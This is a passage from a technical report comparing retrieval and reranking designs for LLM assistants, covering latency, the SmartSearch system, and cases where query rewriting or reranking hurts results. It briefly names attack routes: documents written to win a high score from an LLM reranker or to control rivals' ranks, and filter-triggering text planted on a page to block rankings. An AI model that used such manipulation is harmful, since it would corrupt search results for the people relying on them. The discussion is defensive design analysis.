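| Hybrid and pointwise LLM, 100 calls at once | – | 0.05 s | 0.3 s | 0.35 s |
| Hybrid and pointwise LLM, 8 calls at once | – | 0.05 s | 13 × 0.3 s | 3.95 s |
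| Hybrid and listwise LLM, 9 calls in sequence | – | 0.05 s | 9 × 0.8 s | 7.25 s |

A limit on simultaneous requests can therefore matter more than the choice of model. The nine listwise calls would fit only if each finished in 0.16 seconds. Reranking only 20 candidates would take a single call and bring the total to 0.85 seconds, but it would miss a relevant document in position 30. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-20b with BM25 and monoT5 answered 63.1% of questions correctly when monoT5 reranked 10 passages, 67.4% with 20 and 68.9% with 50.

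Long documents change which request format is faster. With 20 German documents of up to 8,192 tokens each, Perplexity v1.2 took 7.1 seconds to process all of them in one request, while the slowest request took 1.1 seconds when they were sent separately.

Cross-encoders also become slow if they score too many candidates. *CeQe* reports 25 to 86 seconds per query when the cross-encoder reranked everything the lookup returned, so the number of candidates needs a fixed limit.

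### SmartSearch: searching conversations without an LLM

In *SmartSearch*, Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026) tested whether an assistant needs an LLM to search its past conversations. All three work for the company Midbrain, and they took the rival systems' scores from other papers.

SmartSearch first labels and weights each word of the question: 3 for a proper noun, 2 for another noun and 1 for a verb, plus 1 for a named entity. In the question about the hotel limit for Oslo, "Oslo" would weigh 4 and "hotel" 2. BM25 would give a low weight to a name that occurs throughout a conversation, but SmartSearch still gives it a high one. The system then finds every passage that contains at least one of the words as a substring. If necessary, it searches again using new names from those passages.

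Two small models rank what the search found. One is a cross-encoder with 435 million parameters. The other, ColBERT, stores a vector for every token and adds up the best match for each token of the query:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

ColBERT scores a passage by adding up the best match for each query token, so a passage whose best matches for two tokens score 0.9 and 0.7 gets 1.6. SmartSearch merges the cross-encoder and ColBERT rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, weighting them 0.7 and 0.3, and passes about 2,000 words to the answering model.

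The cross-encoder's ranking does more than the substring search to separate useful passages from the rest. On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, the substring search returned an average of 431 of 601 passages, so it hardly narrowed the choice. The cross-encoder improved the mean rank of the first useful passage from 195 to 8. On LongMemEval-S, whose conversations are about 12 times as long, that rank improved from 47 to 2.

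Adding a MiniLM cross-encoder raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 76.8% to 84.7% without changing the amount of text passed on. The full system reached 91.9%, but it also passed on twice as much text and used a revised prompt.

SmartSearch scored 93.5% on LoCoMo, using the answering model and grading method of a rival system, EverMemOS. EverMemOS scored 92.3%, and the model scored 91.2% when given the entire conversation. On LongMemEval-S, SmartSearch scored 88.4% and Memora 87.4%, a difference of five questions out of 500. EverMemOS and Memora both use an LLM to organise memories, and EverMemOS also uses one to search them over several rounds. SmartSearch matched them without using an LLM for either task, but the margins are too small to establish that it is better. Its two scores also come from different versions. The version that scored 93.5% on LoCoMo used a ColBERT index and scored 87.6%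 on LongMemEval-S. The version that scored 88.4% on LongMemEval-S used only substring search and a cross-encoder.

The paper's breakdown by question type appears to contain an error. The rivals' overall scores are consistent with averaging their scores by type, weighted so that single-hop questions count for about 55% and open-ended questions for 6%. With the same weights, SmartSearch would average 89.2%, not 93.5%. Its scores do average 93.5% if its columns are in a different order from the rivals'. In that case, its reported weakness on questions about time is a labelling mistake, and its lead over EverMemOS on open-ended questions shrinks from 26 points to 9.

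Derehag and colleagues report a search time of about 650 milliseconds on a CPU, but they don't name the processor or say how many passages the timing covers. If it covers 431 passages, each took about 1.5 milliseconds to score. In *CeQe*, a BGE cross-encoder took 3.2 milliseconds per passage on an A100, a far faster processor. LoCoMo's passages are short, which explains some of the difference, but an operator should measure the time on their own hardware before relying on it.

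SmartSearch is LLM-free, but the cross-encoder, ColBERT and the small language tool that labels the words are all learned models, although the paper calls ranking the only learned stage. None of these models follows instructions. The results may overstate how well substring search works, because an LLM wrote LoCoMo's conversations and the speakers use names consistently, whereas people more often write "she" or use a nickname.

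*Beyond Top-K* (2026) cites an experiment on conversational memory in which plain text search beat embedding lookup with every combination of agent software and model tested. In the paper's own tests on converted PDF files, however, conversion errors broke many of the text matches.

### When rewriting and reranking make results worse

Query rewriting is riskiest when the original words are exact. Suppose someone searches 10,000 documents for the number INV-20931, which occurs in one email and has a BM25 weight of 8.80. A rewriter adds "invoice", "payment" and "amount", each of which occurs in 500 documents and has a weight of 2.995. A document of the same length that contains all three words once now ranks above the email, because 3 × 2.995 = 8.98. If the rewriter changes the number, the search may not find the email at all.

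Unfamiliar names cause a similar problem. If a company calls its office move "Project Heron", an LLM that has never seen the name may expand the query with words about birds. HyDE, making the same mistake, would search with a whole invented passage on the wrong subject. These examples are inferred from how the methods work, so they don't show how often a good rewriter would make such mistakes.

Derehag and colleagues tested query expansion without an LLM. They tried adding other forms of each search word, such as "ran" for "run", but dropped this because the extra matches made later searches worse. Adding frequent words and new names from the first results lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on LoCoMo's short conversations and raised it by 9.2 points on the longer ones in LongMemEval-S. Expansion helps most when the original search words miss relevant text.

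The best form of a query also depends on the retrieval method. Meng and colleagues used an LLM to turn agents' keyword queries into full questions, which significantly improved embedding lookup and reranking because the embedding and reranking models had been trained on questions. The same rewrite could hurt BM25 results if it drops a quoted phrase.

Reranking can also fail without an attacker. On Touché-2020, a set of debate questions, the best of the 31 systems in *Decision Models as Rerankers* scored 0.411, below BM25's 0.442. When the systems read only the first 1,024 tokens of long German documents, which can leave out the relevant part, all of them scored below the Qwen3 embedding lookup that had supplied the candidates. With 8,192 tokens, 23 of them scored significantly above it.

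*ShopEase* (2026), which describes a smaller system, an assistant for customer support, also reports lower accuracy for its two cross-encoder setups than for embedding lookup alone. The cross-encoder setups were slower too, averaging 142 and 249 milliseconds compared with 46 for embedding lookup.

It is less clear whether adding candidates makes reranking worse. When the decision model Drex Max v1.1 chose among all candidates at once, it scored 0.112 above BM25 on the shortest quarter of requests, but 0.102 and 0.085 below it on the two longest quarters. Longer requests differed in content as well as length, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the number of candidates. Judging passages one at a time raised the model's BEIR score from 0.384 to 0.528, which suggests that it could judge passages individually but not all together. By contrast, Meng and colleagues found that pointwise rerankers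 generally improved as the number of passages rose from 10 to 50.

A small LLM can be slower and less accurate than a cross-encoder. On the test queries of *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), listwise ranking with Llama-3.2-1B took over 53 minutes and reached a mean reciprocal rank of 60.4, while a MiniLM cross-encoder took 27 seconds and reached 71.6.

Hosted models can also fail to return a ranking. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the queries in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, and Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of those sent to Gemini Decision 1. One German forum page appeared in 61 blocked queries and in none that the model answered. An attacker might add to a page words that trigger the filter, which would stop the ranking for every query that returns that page. Sending the passages separately after a block recovered most of the lost accuracy.

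### Choosing a design

The table combines results from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. BrowseComp-Plus figures are for gpt-oss-20b searching passages.

| Design | Accuracy without an attack | Time | Cost | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | complete for exact strings, none for other wordings | milliseconds or less | no model calls | a hostile document that contains the string |
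| BM25 | 0.493 on TREC DL, 0.137 on BRIGHT, 57.2% on BrowseComp-Plus | 0.5 ms in *ShopEase* | no model calls | copied query words |
| Embedding lookup | 41.7% on BrowseComp-Plus with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 46 ms in *ShopEase* | one encoder run | text written to match the query's vector |
| Hybrid | recall about 10% above BM25 in *CeQe* | 29–58 ms | one encoder run | text that matches in both ways |
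| Cross-encoder | 0.701 on TREC DL, 0.121 on BRIGHT with MiniLM-L6 | 44–410 ms for 128 passages on an A100 | one small-model run per passage | an overrated document |
| LLM reranker, one document per prompt | about 10 points above BM25 in *SciClaimSeekers* | 6.5 s on two A40s | one call per document | a request for a high score |
| LLM reranker, several documents per prompt | 0.729 on TREC DL 2019 with Llama-3.3-70B | 9 calls in sequence if listwise | 180 passages read for 100 candidates if listwise | control over rivals' ranks |
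| Query rewriting | better or worse, depending on the query | one call before the search | one call | leaked data or a missing filter |
| Repeated LLM search | 57.2% with BM25, 68.9% with monoT5 added | about 30 searches | $1.20–2.40 per question with GPT-5.2 | results that steer later searches |

When a finance team looks up private invoices by number, a fixed pattern can extract the number from the question and ordinary software can add the permission filter, so neither step needs an LLM. The index should store the number in its own field, checked when the file arrives, because PDF conversion may have damaged it in the text. If nothing matches, the assistant should report that rather than fall back on embedding lookup, because INV-20931 and INV-20913 may have almost the same vector but belong to different customers.

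**A company document search.** Employees ask about hotel limits in their own words, so exact matching isn't enough. A reasonable design filters by permission, runs BM25 and embedding lookup on passages, and has a cross-encoder rank the first 100. With MiniLM as the cross-encoder and the times *CeQe* reports for an A100, a search would take about 0.1 seconds in total. Because of results like *ShopEase*'s, the company should first test the design with and without the cross-encoder on a few hundred real questions with known answers. Follow-up questions such as "And for Bergen?" need rewriting. The rewriter can work from the employee's messages alone, without web pages or documents, and searching with both the original and the rewritten question limits the damage from a bad rewrite. If many of the test questions need reasoning, a larger model could rank the passages, one per prompt so that a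 malicious passage can't affect other passages' scores.

**Open web search.** For an ordinary question, one search with results reranked by a cross-encoder should be enough. A question that needs evidence from several pages needs an agent, because each query depends on the previous results. The LLM must write the queries but doesn't need to rank the results, since monoT5 did as well on BrowseComp-Plus as a reranker that reasons in text. A limit of perhaps 30 searches, close to gpt-oss-20b's average, would control the cost. If the question also involves company files, the assistant can finish its web searches before opening the files, so that the prompt contains no private text when the LLM writes queries for an outside search engine.
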